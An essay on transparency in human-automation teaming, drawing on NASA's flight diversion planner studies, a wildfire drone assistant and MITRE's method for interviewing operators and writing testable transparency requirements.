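# Transparency requirements for intelligent systems: fitting the operator's mental model and taking in the operator's knowledge

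## What a transparent system owes its operator

In research on how people work with automation, transparency is the degree to which a person can tell what a system is doing, why, and what will happen next. Regulators often use the word more broadly, to mean openness about an organisation, its data or its algorithms. Here it refers to what a pilot, a dispatcher or a soldier needs from a machine to do a job with it. Much of the research comes from aviation and defence, where people have worked alongside automation for decades and misplaced reliance on it has led to accidents.

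Suppose a passenger on an airliner crossing the western United States has chest pains. The pilot uses a planning tool to decide where to land, and it ranks Cheyenne, Wyoming, above Denver, even though Denver is much larger and presumably has better hospitals. The screen shows a score for each airport but not how it was calculated, so the pilot can't tell whether Denver ranked lower because of, say, a thunderstorm on the approach or a gap in the tool's database. Suppose the pilot also knows that a medical crew is already waiting at a Denver gate, but has no way to enter this into the tool. The pilot must then either accept Cheyenne without knowing why it ranked higher, or go to Denver and ignore whatever the tool got right.

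The machine gives the pilot no reasons for its scores and no way to enter what the pilot knows. These problems are separate, because a designer could add a full explanation of Denver's score and still leave the pilot no way to correct it.

The operator is the person who works with the system during the task and is responsible for the outcome, here the pilot rather than the engineer who wrote the planner. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain and predict its behavior. The pilot has a good mental model of the aircraft but probably a thin one of the planner. Situation awareness concerns the present moment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and projecting what comes next.

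Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. According to Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, users have calibrated their trust when they have a mental model of the system, rely on it within its capabilities and know its limits. Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation to a NATO working group, described the aim as more trust in automation when that is appropriate and less when it is not. A display that persuaded a pilot to accept every recommendation would fail by this standard.

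### Three accounts of transparency

Researchers differ slightly on whether transparency is a property of the machine or a state of the person using it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US science academies, adopts an older definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, defines it as the operator's awareness of what an autonomous agent does, decides and intends. The choice of definition affects how a system is judged. Evaluators using the first may be tempted to inspect only the screen, whereas the second requires them to find out what operators understood.

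*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) divides the information a system has to convey into two kinds. Robot-to-human transparency covers what the system needs to present to its users before, during or after they interact with it. This includes conditions in the surroundings that may affect its performance, so a planner would have to show that its weather feed had dropped out. Robot-of-human transparency covers the person and the teamwork. The system has to show users that it is aware of both and how it interprets them. For example, a planner might display its assumptions that the crew's priority is the passenger's heart problem and that the first officer is handling the radio.

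Under both of Lyons's headings, information travels from the system to the person, though the second, robot-of-human transparency, is easy to misread as the reverse. It gives the pilot a chance to notice that the planner's model of the crew's goals is wrong, but correcting that model requires some other means. Lyons and Havig come closer to a two-way idea when they write that people and machines need shared awareness and shared intent to work well as a team.

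Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory took Endsley's three steps as their frame. Their 2014 model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, has three levels, one to support each step:

1. What the system is doing: its current state, goals and plan. (The planner proposes Cheyenne and is working from a cardiac emergency.)
2. Why it is doing that: the reasoning and the constraints behind the plan. (Storms lie across the Denver approach.)
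3. What will happen next, and how uncertain that is. (Landing in 24 minutes, with some chance that the storms reach Cheyenne too.)

The levels are cumulative, and in most of the experiments that the National Academies committee reviewed, operators did better as designers added them. Placing uncertainty at the top level is perhaps too simple, because Endsley and Jones, whom the committee also cites, find it at every step. The data may be old or in conflict, the system may classify them wrongly, the projection may be off, and the chosen action may fail even if the projection is right. A pilot who sees only "70 per cent" next to an airport cannot tell which of these uncertainties the number includes.

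Chen's group later extended the model to teamwork and to transparency in both directions. In the Army laboratory's release, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), Chen reasoned that the human's transparency should help the agent plan and perform, just as the agent's transparency helps the human. The group's studies had demonstrated the benefit to the human, but the benefit to the agent was still a hypothesis. Four years later, the National Academies committee still listed the value of human transparency to the machine as a research question, and said that nobody had yet established the benefits of having people explain their goals to an AI teammate.

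NASA's Ames Research Center in California arrived at its own account by building tools for airline dispatchers and pilots. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, begin with four complaints about automation. It is brittle: it works well over a range of situations and needs a person at the boundaries. It is opaque. People rely on it too much or too little. And people who mostly watch it lose their grasp of the situation, so that they often recover badly when it fails. The Ames answer consists of three tenets:

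- Transparency, which includes giving the rationale for a recommendation and the system's confidence in it, in language the operator shares.
- Two-way communication ("bi-directional" in the NASA papers), through which operator and system can negotiate a decision.
- Operator-directed action. The operator decides who does what, often by calling a "play", a package agreed in advance that sets out a goal and the tasks of each party.

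The group used "operator-directed" to mean that automation should be adaptable rather than adaptive. The operator changes the division of work, and the system infers as little as possible about the operator's intent. The position has since softened. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, acknowledged that letting operators reassign tasks simply by acting, as when a pilot takes the stick, requires some inference about intent, which "can be problematic". The paper also added shared situation awareness and meaningful human control to the list, and called the list incomplete.

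Of the three accounts, only NASA's makes it a founding requirement that operators can add their knowledge to the system. Lyons and the original three-level model are better guides to what information the system should give the operator.

### Why disclosure is not enough

The Ames slides state their conclusions more fully than their reasoning. Written out as premises, the case for a shared language is roughly this:

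1. A machine often reaches a decision through quantities and operations that a person facing the same decision would not use.
2. Showing those quantities to the person therefore does not, by itself, produce understanding.
3. The operator needs understanding in order to know when to rely on the system.
4. So the system has to translate its reasoning into the operator's terms.

NASA's diversion planner estimates the risk of a route by multiplying probabilities of success, while a pilot thinks about weather, runway length and how far away the hospital is. Lachter and colleagues report that pilots found the planner's numeric output misleading, and the team replaced it with descriptions in ordinary English.

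Older evidence suggests that full disclosure disappoints people. MYCIN, an expert system that Buchanan and Shortliffe described in 1984, explained its conclusions by printing the chain of rules it had followed. According to the National Academies committee, such traces helped trust and insight but rested on a narrow view of what people want from an explanation. The committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for the extreme form, in which a system recites its entire thought process. Such a recital gives listeners more than they wanted, and at worst it depends on a kind of reasoning they do not follow.

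Operators tend not to understand unfamiliar numbers, but training can weaken that tendency. Pilots, for example, learn to understand indicated airspeed, which is really a pressure measurement. How far training helps depends on the machine. The committee expects people to find it increasingly hard to keep an accurate mental model of systems that learn and change after the operators' training has ended, so the displays for those systems must do more to help operators understand them.

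Translation can also raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. The committee draws on Lee and See's 2004 model, in which people trust partly from feeling, partly by analogy with familiar patterns and partly from following the reasoning. A system that talks like a pilot gains some of a pilot's credibility by analogy, whatever it says. Other studies in the same review found that explanations can raise trust even when they contain no meaningful new information. If a missing database entry had caused Denver's low score, a planner that reported "Denver: poor weather" would therefore be worse than one that printed a baffling decimal, because the decimal would at least leave the pilot suspicious. The argument's conclusion holds only if the translation is faithful to the calculation that produced the recommendation, a condition the slides do not spell out.

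Some systems may be unable to meet that condition. The same committee thought that a deep, causal explanation of deep-learning systems might not be possible, and Lachter and colleagues had warned in 2017 that two-way communication might not suit automation that lacks explicit structure, such as neural networks. Language models, which are also neural networks, can produce a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation, but its fluency is not evidence that it describes how the recommendation arose.

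### Why the operator needs a way in

The other NASA argument concerns brittleness.

1. Every automated system meets conditions that its designers did not plan for, and there it may fail.
2. The operator often holds the information that the system is missing.
3. A system that cannot take that information in cannot use it.
4. So there must be a way for the operator to put it in.

This information can be ordinary. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues give the example of a medical diversion in which the pilot knows more than the automation about the medical facilities around particular airports. They add that automation may especially lack information about other people, who usually set the objectives. The crew tends to learn about an airline's wishes, a passenger's condition or a controller's tone of voice before any of these are entered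 in a database.

This argument assumes that operators know something the system doesn't, which may not hold as automation improves. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. If that is right, operators have less to contribute as the machine improves, and may have little to offer when it does need help. The conundrum probably affects their knowledge of the current situation more than their background knowledge. A pilot who has stopped watching the fuel may still know Denver well. Lachter and colleagues reply that negotiating with the automation will keep people engaged. That is plausible, but their slides present it as a design rationale, not an experimental finding.

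Both arguments lead to a condition of symmetry, that each side can inform, question and monitor the other. NASA's model for this is crew resource management, the training that airlines adopted after accidents in which sound aircraft crashed because crews worked badly together. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew, distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator, let their aircraft fly into the ground. The training teaches captains to listen and junior officers to speak up, and everyone to watch everyone else's work without giving or taking offence. Shively and colleagues carry it over to machines nearly point by point:

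| | From system to operator | From operator to system |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives alerts, options and its level of confidence | Supplies facts that the sensors and databases lack |
| Ask | Requests confirmation before going on past a hazard | Asks why Cheyenne came first, and what about Denver |
| Monitor | Checks whether the crew does its tasks in time | Checks the logic, and that the automation is working as intended |

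In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues argue for transparency in both directions because people and artificial agents work better together when each better understands the other's capabilities, limits and context.

The symmetry applies to communication but not to authority. Shively and colleagues expect the human to remain pilot in command, and responsible, for the foreseeable future, but they allow exceptions. If a pilot collapses, or leaves the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation might contact air traffic control or even take over the aircraft. To detect a collapse, it might track the pilot's heart rate and gaze. This is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier wish to keep guesses about the operator to a minimum, and a designer who adopts the monitoring row of the table will face the same conflict.

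### Transparency and explainability

The National Academies committee treats display transparency and explainability as separate components of transparency in the broad sense, although people often use "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably. Display transparency gives operators a real-time understanding of the system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability looks backward, to the logic or factors on which the system based an action or recommendation. The committee thinks the two help operators in different ways. When events move fast, operators decide from the display, and explanations mainly improve their mental model for next time. When operators have time to take in an explanation, it can inform the decision directly.

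The pilot's question about Denver falls on both sides of this distinction. The pilot is requesting an explanation of a recommendation, but needs it before turning the aircraft. Chen's middle level puts the same "why" on the live display. A crew has no time to read even a short reason during a collision warning. In a diversion, it may have some minutes to decide, so the practical solution is to show a reason short enough to read at a glance, with the longer account available behind it.

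Researchers disagree about how much information a system should display in real time. Endsley and others argue that learning systems will leave operators with outdated mental models, which makes the live display more important. Christopher Miller argues that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to review a machine's reasoning, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee left the question to research and expected the answer to vary with the kind of operation and the time available.

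### Five requirements

The arguments above yield five requirements for a system that advises or acts for an operator. Practitioners have reached similar ones. The *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (MITRE, 2018), published by an American non-profit that does research for the government, has a heading on shedding light on information sources. It also provides for specifying constraints and for evaluating solutions with the user in control.

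1. The system presents its reasoning in the operator's terms, and the presentation is faithful to the calculation. The pilot reads that storms lie across the Denver approach, and they are what lowered the score.
2. It adapts what it shows to the person and the moment. Shively's slides put the problem as one of Goldilocks, with overload on one side and a misinformed pilot on the other. How to adapt is less clear: Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that operators who could choose their own level of transparency used automation no more accurately than operators with a fixed level.
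3. It shows where its information comes from and how good it is. A storm report from five minutes ago and one from two hours ago should not look alike.
4. The operator can add facts, constraints and priorities. The pilot enters the medical crew at the Denver gate, rules out short runways, or makes time to treatment count for more. This depends on the operator's terms, since nobody can correct a factor that he or she does not recognise on the screen.
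5. The operator can propose a solution for the system to evaluate. Shively and colleagues wrote in 2018 that automation typically could not do this, and suggested a "scratch pad" on which an operator would enter a course of action and get back its predicted risk, fuel use and arrival time. The pilot enters Denver, by a route around the storms, and sees how it compares with Cheyenne.

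## The flight diversion planner as a worked case

NASA had been developing its diversion planner for years before researchers at Ames wrote their principles for human-machine teamwork. Pilots and dispatchers tried early versions and had trouble following them. The group then rebuilt the display and compared it with a plainer one.

The work was part of a larger project on whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe the idea that automation and an operator on the ground would take over part of the second pilot's job. This operator would resemble today's airline dispatcher, who shares responsibility for a flight with its captain.

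### What the planner computes

The planner uses the aircraft's position and condition, the terrain, and current weather reports and forecasts to look for runways the aircraft could reach. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a version that considered runways within 200 nautical miles (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). If the aircraft is damaged, the planner estimates how the damage changes the way it flies and proposes only manoeuvres that are still possible, such as gentler turns.

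Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, set out how the planner arrives at a risk figure. It assesses each phase of the flight separately:

- En route: the distance, the turns, the weather along the way and the terrain.
- Approach: the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the weather near the airport.
- Landing: the runway's length, width and surface, the wind, and the speed at which the aircraft has to land.

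It then combines these into the probability of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. A 34 per cent chance of success means that the pilot will probably have to break off the approach and try again or go elsewhere. It is easy to misread as a two-in-three chance of a crash, and Ho and colleagues had to explain the correct meaning to pilots during training.

From 2007 to 2012, the flight diversion planner was the Emergency Landing Planner, a cockpit aid for fires, physical damage and failed controls. A risk figure was nearly enough for that purpose, because time and safety outweigh almost everything else in such emergencies. From 2013, its developers turned it into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a ground station tool that also handled bad weather, sick passengers and milder failures. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter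 and colleagues) describes this later version, and the slides for the same talk (Brandt, Russell and colleagues) give the tool's history.

Because these cases involve trade-offs, the newer planner evaluates fuel, distance, arrival time, services and medical facilities as well as risk. Each factor has a factor weight, which sets how much it counts. The planner combines the weighted evaluations into an overall score for each airport and ranks the airports by score. This makes ranking easy but hides the trade-offs. Two airports can score almost the same even though one is safe but far from a hospital and the other is riskier but close to one.

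### What pilots made of the early versions

Ho and colleagues summarize a simulator study by the planner's developers, in which pilots who had the planner generally decided faster and better in very poor weather. But many preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and winds, and those who chose a worse diversion to get a long runway tended to crash fatally in the simulator. Ho and colleagues thought these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

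They tested the idea on 12 commercial pilots, using PowerPoint slides instead of a live simulator. Every pilot could see the routes and the information behind them. One condition showed only this, a second added the chance of success, and a third also gave reasons, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing. The amount of explanation affected trust. In 2016, Joseph Lyons and colleagues published what appears to be the same experiment and reported that trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons.

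In half of the six scenarios, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's illness, so its recommendation was not the best. A pilot with calibrated trust should have relied on the planner less in those scenarios. The trust questionnaire could not show whether pilots did so, because they filled it in after each pair of scenarios, and a pair could contain one scenario of each kind.

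Sadler and colleagues tested the three levels of explanation in a realistic ground station, where 12 pilots diverted six aircraft per scenario under time pressure. Trust again rose with explanation, and pilots checked less. Without an explanation, they looked up the airport weather or approach charts behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time. When the display showed the probability, alone or with reasons, they did so 28 to 44 per cent of the time. Showing the probability also reduced how often they looked for alternatives when the planner rated the risk as low, from 74 per cent of the time to around 38 per cent. When it rated the risk as high, they looked for alternatives about three-quarters of the time, whatever the display showed. They seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk, but not that it had found the best diversion.

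Adding reasons to the probability made no detectable difference to how much pilots checked. Explanation also did not clearly change what they decided. Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but they found no significant effect in their analysis.

It is hard to say whether the drop in checking was good. The planner always recommended the option it calculated to be best, so the experiment had no planned errors for a careful pilot to catch. The results therefore cannot show whether the pilots' trust became better calibrated or merely increased. Some pilots had also evidently not understood the planner's logic. In the closing interview, one suggested that it use a different decision method, which was effectively the one it already used.

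Five dispatchers and five pilots tried an early build of a ground station for monitoring many aircraft. The clearest complaint came from a participant who told Battiste and colleagues, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing," and suggested weather, distance and time as possibilities. The participant therefore skewed decisions "more toward a personal judgment". Another participant was enthusiastic because the station displayed the airport's weather broadcast, which could be used to check the recommendation. Battiste and colleagues report that operators of this build could already adjust how much each factor counted. If so, the puzzled participant could change the planner's priorities without clearly seeing what they were.

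### The redesign, feature by feature

In the redesigned station that Brandt and colleagues describe, a diversion begins when the operator calls one of 13 plays, each for a particular kind of event. Calling a play starts the planner with weights preset for that event and brings up a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

The planner shows its results in a table, with a column for each recommended airport and a row for each factor. The table gives plain descriptions along with familiar quantities, such as distances in nautical miles. In Brandt and colleagues' example, the medical play puts extra weight on arrival time and on the distance to medical facilities. Cheyenne ranks first because a trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the runway.

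A pilot who wondered whether a thunderstorm or a gap in the database had counted against Denver can now read the reason and dispute it. For example, the table lists trauma care, which is for serious injuries, but a passenger with chest pains may need a cardiac unit instead. The pilot could not have seen this mismatch from a single score.

Sliders above the table show the weights. An operator who thinks arrival time matters more than a nearby hospital can move the sliders, run the planner again and see whether the ranking changes.

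A window on the map shows the weather broadcast for the recommended airport, details of the runway, a rating of the route and short statements of the planner's reasons. The broadcast doesn't depend on the planner's calculations, so operators can use it to check the recommendation. Operators can open the same window for airports the planner did not recommend, so a pilot who still prefers Denver can find out what is wrong with it.

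The redesign had its own transparency problem. Participants did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve, which Brandt and colleagues list among the things they "didn't get quite right". Since the play sets the weights, an operator who misunderstands it will probably misread the ranking too.

### Six operators, with and without the new features

To test the redesign, Brandt and colleagues recruited four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots with more than 10,000 flying hours each. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new features and one without. They followed up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions per scenario, and the researchers varied which version came first. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*,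 analysed what the same six people did. The two versions of the station compare as follows:

| Feature | New version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of airports | Yes | Yes |
| Plays | Yes | Yes |
| Table of factors | Yes | No |
| Visible, adjustable weights | Yes | No |
| Checklist | On screen, with some tasks automated | On paper |
| Airport weather broadcast | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings on request for other airports | Yes | Yes |
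| Statements of the planner's reasons | Yes | Yes, according to Brandt and colleagues; no, according to Strybel and colleagues |

So the experiment did not test the weather broadcast or the ratings on request, and may not have tested the statements of reasons. It tested the other features together, so if operators did better with the new version, the table, the sliders or the on-screen checklist could each have been responsible.

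With the new features, operators' confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions rose from 6.33 to 7.83 on a nine-point scale (p = .01, so a difference this large would arise about once in a hundred such experiments if the features had no effect). Their confidence in the planner's own recommendations rose almost as much, from 5.33 to 6.67, but the six operators varied so much that chance could explain the difference (p = .17). Their stated willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation barely changed, from 5.17 to 5.67. Brandt and colleagues give figures for five such comparisons, and only the difference in operators' confidence in their own choices was statistically significant. One participant thought that the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

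All six participants preferred the new version when asked to compare the two directly. Their average rating was 8.5 on a scale from 1 for the plain version to 9 for the new one. They liked the table and the weights, and said they would want such a tool for real flights. These answers are encouraging for a design team but weak evidence of better decisions, especially as the participants could easily tell which version the researchers had worked on.

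Operators also rated their workload at intervals during the scenarios, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Shively reports an average of 1.7 with the new features and 2.3 without them (p = .07). Both averages are low, so there was little workload for the new features to reduce.

The behavioral data are less favorable to the new features. Strybel and colleagues found that operators took 101.2 seconds per change of flight plan with the features and 63.7 seconds without them (p = .026). Operators also looked at the planner's display for nearly twice as long, 53.6 seconds compared with 27.5. They spent some of that time moving sliders, but even when they didn't use the sliders, they looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds (p = .08 compared with the version without the features). Battiste and colleagues later cited the gaze data as further evidence of lower workload, which is hard to reconcile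 with these figures.

An airliner at cruising speed covers nearly five nautical miles in the extra 37 seconds. That delay may be justified if it leads to a better airport, but it is harder to justify if the operator ends up choosing the same one. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better diversions but did not answer the question. The operators also spent less time on the other displays, including the flight instruments and airport charts (9.6 seconds against 15.5, p = .06). Strybel and colleagues had planned to treat such glances as a possible sign that operators were verifying the recommendation. On that reading, the richer display led operators to check the recommendation more against the planner's own information and less against the other displays.

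The record of which weights each operator changed is probably the most useful result for a designer. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six operators changed the weight for distance. In the medical emergency, only one operator changed any weight. If nearly every operator corrects the same weight in the same situation, the preset for that play is probably wrong, and a designer can learn this from the record without a questionnaire.

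Shively (2017) summarized the project for a NATO working group in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* and wrote that the data suggested "potential advantages and disadvantages". It would be hard to claim more, because the study had only six participants and did not measure how good the diversions were.

### Twelve pilots and a tablet

For the next experiment, the researchers put the planner, the plays and the checklists on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew six flights on which something went wrong, from minor faults to severe emergencies. They had the new features on three flights, and a bare list of recommended airports and the usual paper checklists on the other three.

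*Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming in Cockpit Applications* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) found that this time pilots took about as long to deal with the problem with the new features as without them, and reported the same workload and situation awareness. A separate analysis of the ratings, *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues), also found no significant difference in workload or awareness. The pilots still preferred the new features on four of the five questions comparing the two conditions, all except the one about situation awareness.

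Battiste and colleagues write in their abstract that the pilots reported a reduced workload, but in the body of the paper they report no difference. Both may accurately reflect what pilots said. People asked at the end of the day which version was easier may well name the one they liked, even if they rated both the same straight after flying. The ratings made after each flight are the better evidence because the pilots gave them before their preferences had time to affect their memories.

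The sliders had been popular with the dispatchers, but five of the 12 pilots never used them and two more used them on only one flight. Strybel and colleagues considered that sliders might be a poor means of two-way communication, but also noted that the pilots had received minimal training on the tools. Pilots may also have less attention to spare for sliders than dispatchers do, because they are flying the aircraft.

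In the most severe emergencies, four of the 12 pilots accepted the planner's first choice when they could see its factors and weights, compared with six when they could not. A few in each condition rejected every option on the list. These numbers are too small to show that transparency made pilots more critical, but they do not support the idea that it makes people more compliant. Strybel and colleagues suggested that transparency may matter less when a decision has to be quick.

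When the tablet had the new features, pilots who spent a larger share of their time looking at it reported a lower workload. That could mean the features helped those who used them, or it could equally mean that pilots who were coping well had time to look at the tablet.

Cover and colleagues also report a complaint about the tablet's map, which did not show storms. The planner routed aircraft around storms, so pilots sometimes saw it avoid what looked like clear air and wondered why. No change of wording could have fixed this, because even with a perfectly accurate table of factors, the route would still look like a mistake to pilots who could not see the storms.

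### From plays to a wildfire assistant

NASA carried plays over into later projects and made them more flexible. Shively and colleagues proposed "working agreements", which also specify the conditions for transferring a responsibility. Shively later described three levels of authority over a task. The automation can act and then inform the operator, act unless the operator vetoes it, or offer options and wait. As the automation improves and people come to trust it, it can be allowed to act on a task where it previously waited, while the rest of the procedure stays the same.

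Such a scheme relies heavily on measuring trust. Before moving a task up a grade, an airline would need to know whether its dispatchers trust the planner more because it has been right more often, or only because its explanations are more pleasant to read. None of the planner studies distinguished between these two causes.

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, used plays in a simulated wildfire. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones that were mapping the spread of the fire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to stop it. The plays could send drones back to base, land them immediately or give one drone's remaining route to another. In half the trials, the pilots also had an assistant that scored the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and reported changes in a chat window. A pilot could type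 "why" to learn the reason for a change. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it in the menu, ready for the pilot to preview, change or carry out.

The questionnaires that pilots filled in after each trial showed no significant difference in workload, situation awareness or trust with and without the assistant. In two scenarios, however, more pilots acted when they had the assistant. When a drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast, two of the ten pilots acted without the assistant, and most of the others did not notice the problem. All ten acted with it. When the weather closed in on all four drones, five of the ten acted without the assistant and all ten with it.

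Dulchinos and colleagues called the study exploratory and reported no significant differences in objective performance, but the battery result is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight pilots acted with the assistant but not without it, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

The standard awareness ratings were nearly the same with the assistant (27.25 out of a possible 46) and without it (27.40), even though most pilots had missed a failing battery in one of the conditions. Pilots who don't notice a problem have no reason to report poor awareness of it. In a questionnaire after each block of trials, however, the pilots agreed more strongly that the station with the assistant gave them enough awareness to handle unplanned events. The planner studies also relied mainly on ratings, so they may have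 missed real effects, good or bad.

The wildfire result is stronger evidence for alerts than for explanations. The pilots without the assistant had to spot the failing battery themselves, while the others received a message about it and a suggested remedy. Several participants wanted the assistant to give its reasons unprompted. Nine of the ten followed its recommendations in both scenarios, and the remaining pilot acted before a recommendation arrived. Only half previewed a play before carrying it out. The researchers scripted the warnings in advance and describe no case in which the recommended play was wrong, so it is unknown how many of these pilots would have caught a bad recommendation.

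## Finding out how operators think and writing testable requirements

NASA's developers learned what confused pilots about the diversion planner largely by building it and watching people use it. Asking operators how they think before building a system takes less effort. The usual way to do this is cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for working out which decisions a job involves, what cues and goals people use to make them, and what makes them hard.

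Designers rarely connect such methods to the word "transparency". In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) complained that people use the word freely although nobody has made clear what it means as a design requirement. They screened 76 research papers, summarised 39 of them and sorted the advice into ten themes. The following year, MITRE published a systems engineering guide with a procedure based on those themes, in which a team interviews operators, sorts their answers and writes requirements from them. The guide is practical advice, and MITRE reports no comparison between systems designed with and without the procedure.

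### The interview

Before the first interview, the team learns the vocabulary of the job from manuals and former operators. It then looks for people who have done the work recently or who train others to do it. MITRE sets a minimum of three to five experts per role, so a tool for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews.

That is enough to stop one person's habits from dominating, but not enough to find every way of thinking. Suppose a quarter of an airline's dispatchers handle medical diversions in a distinctive way. Five interviewees picked at random would include none of them about 24 per cent of the time, and three would include none about 42 per cent of the time.

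Each interview lasts about 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system, then asks the expert to name their three to five main tasks and say which are mentally hardest. The interviewer also asks how the expert uses existing automation, which may differ from what its designers intended.

MITRE tells interviewers to reassure people that the system will not replace them, but interviewers should say this only if it is true. NASA's planner, for example, was part of the single-pilot project, and a co-pilot who learned this only after the interview would have good reason to regret being frank.

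The opening part also includes a question about a real incident, adapted from the Critical Decision Method. The expert might describe a time when information was missing or when it was hard to choose between options. A full incident review can take an hour, but this version only collects a quick example. MITRE allows interviewers to skip the question when time is short. For a diversion tool that is probably a mistake, because an incident shows what the operator did, while general questions tend to bring out what the operator thinks people should do.

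The remaining 60 minutes go to the Knowledge Audit, a set of questions that ask for short, concrete examples of expertise. MITRE adapted an older version to ask about working with machines. It has seven areas, shown here with one question from each in shortened form:

| Area | Sample question | What the planner's designers might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | When did you need historical information to decide what to do? | Whether dispatchers discount forecasts for airports where forecasts are often wrong |
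| Big picture | When were you confused about what your system was doing? | Which parts of a ranking need explaining |
| Anomalies | In which conditions does your system usually give unreliable information? | Where the planner should warn about its own data |
| Noticing | When did you miss something important because it did not stand out? | Which changes deserve an alert |
| Self-monitoring | What would worry you if a newcomer took over your job? | What experienced dispatchers know without thinking about it |
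| Improvising | When did you have to make up a plan quickly? | What operators need to be able to tell the planner |
| Job smarts | What local knowledge would automation need to be useful? | What the database lacks |

Experts often speak vaguely because they don't want to bore the interviewer. If someone says that the job is "to enforce the schedule", the interviewer can ask about a time when that was difficult. The guide also lists the kinds of information to listen for under each heading, but warns against reading it out as questions.

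Its advice to think twice about audio recording is more dated. It was based on the time needed to transcribe an interview, and software now does most of the transcription. A recording also preserves the operator's exact words, which a designer needs in order to write a display in the operator's terms. An interviewer taking notes may replace "the ride's going to be rough" with "turbulence" without anyone noticing.

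### Sorting the answers

The team next goes through the notes and labels, or "codes", each useful statement with the themes it concerns. The ten themes are:

- Observability: what the automation is doing and how it arrives at its results.
- Predictability: what it will do next, and how the situation is likely to develop.
- Directing attention: what it should point out, and when it may interrupt.
- Exploring the solution space: how operator and system find and compare different options.
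- Adaptability: how they cope with the unexpected.
- Directability: how the operator changes the system's priorities, redirects it or overrides it.
- Calibrated trust: when to rely on the system and when to watch it more closely.
- Common ground: which goals, assumptions and intentions the two share.
- Information presentation: how to make information easy to take in.
- Design process: how the design team involves operators and checks its ideas.

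Interviews seldom produce material on the design process, which varies little between fields. Even nine themes are a lot for one conversation. McDermott and colleagues proposed choosing three to five in advance, favouring those that come up constantly in the work, cause difficulty or decide whether the mission succeeds. MITRE's interviewers chose six for an Army planning tool.

A coder should give each statement no more than two or three labels and keep enough context for it to make sense later. For example, a note that one interviewee wanted to be able to annotate equipment status means little unless it also records that this person sometimes knew about a fault and wanted to mark the equipment as unfit for the mission.

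Coding can also hide what a person needs. An Army planner wanted to override the automation's route analysis because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. The guide classifies this as directability, and a developer who saw only that label might add an override button. But if the system could take in the creek's condition from the planner and recalculate, the planner could keep the rest of the analysis.

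A team can write requirements from the coded notes in two ways. Working top-down, it starts from MITRE's list of general requirements, most of which cite the research behind them, and uses the interviews to make them specific. For example, the general requirement that operators can redirect the automation's tasks becomes two requirements for an autonomous telescope. The operator must be able to change the scan pattern and to intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome. McDermott and colleagues give an example closer to the pilot's problem in Denver, based on the general requirement that people can enter information the algorithms did not account for. For a military logistics tool, this means that a commander can enter how fast the troops will move, given casualties and the weight of their supplies, and that the tool uses this speed to calculate fuel.

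Working bottom-up, the team groups similar quotations and writes a user story for each group, in the form "As a (role), I want (something) so that (reason)". These stories reflect the operators' actual work but can miss anything that no interviewee mentioned. The top-down route can miss needs specific to medical diversions, because the general list doesn't include them. A team that has used one route can check its results against the other with fairly little effort.

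The general list needs this work before anyone builds from it. Some entries combine several demands, and some contradict each other because MITRE did not intend them all for the same system. Others cannot be verified as written, such as the demand that automation behave predictably "under all circumstances".

### From a remark to a pass criterion

The requirement "The system shall be transparent" is too vague to test. Suppose the planner's developers point to a screen that lists all 40 of its inputs, but pilots complain that they still can't tell why it ranked Denver second. Both groups can cite the requirement in their favor, because it doesn't specify who must understand what, in which situation, how quickly, or how to test whether they do.

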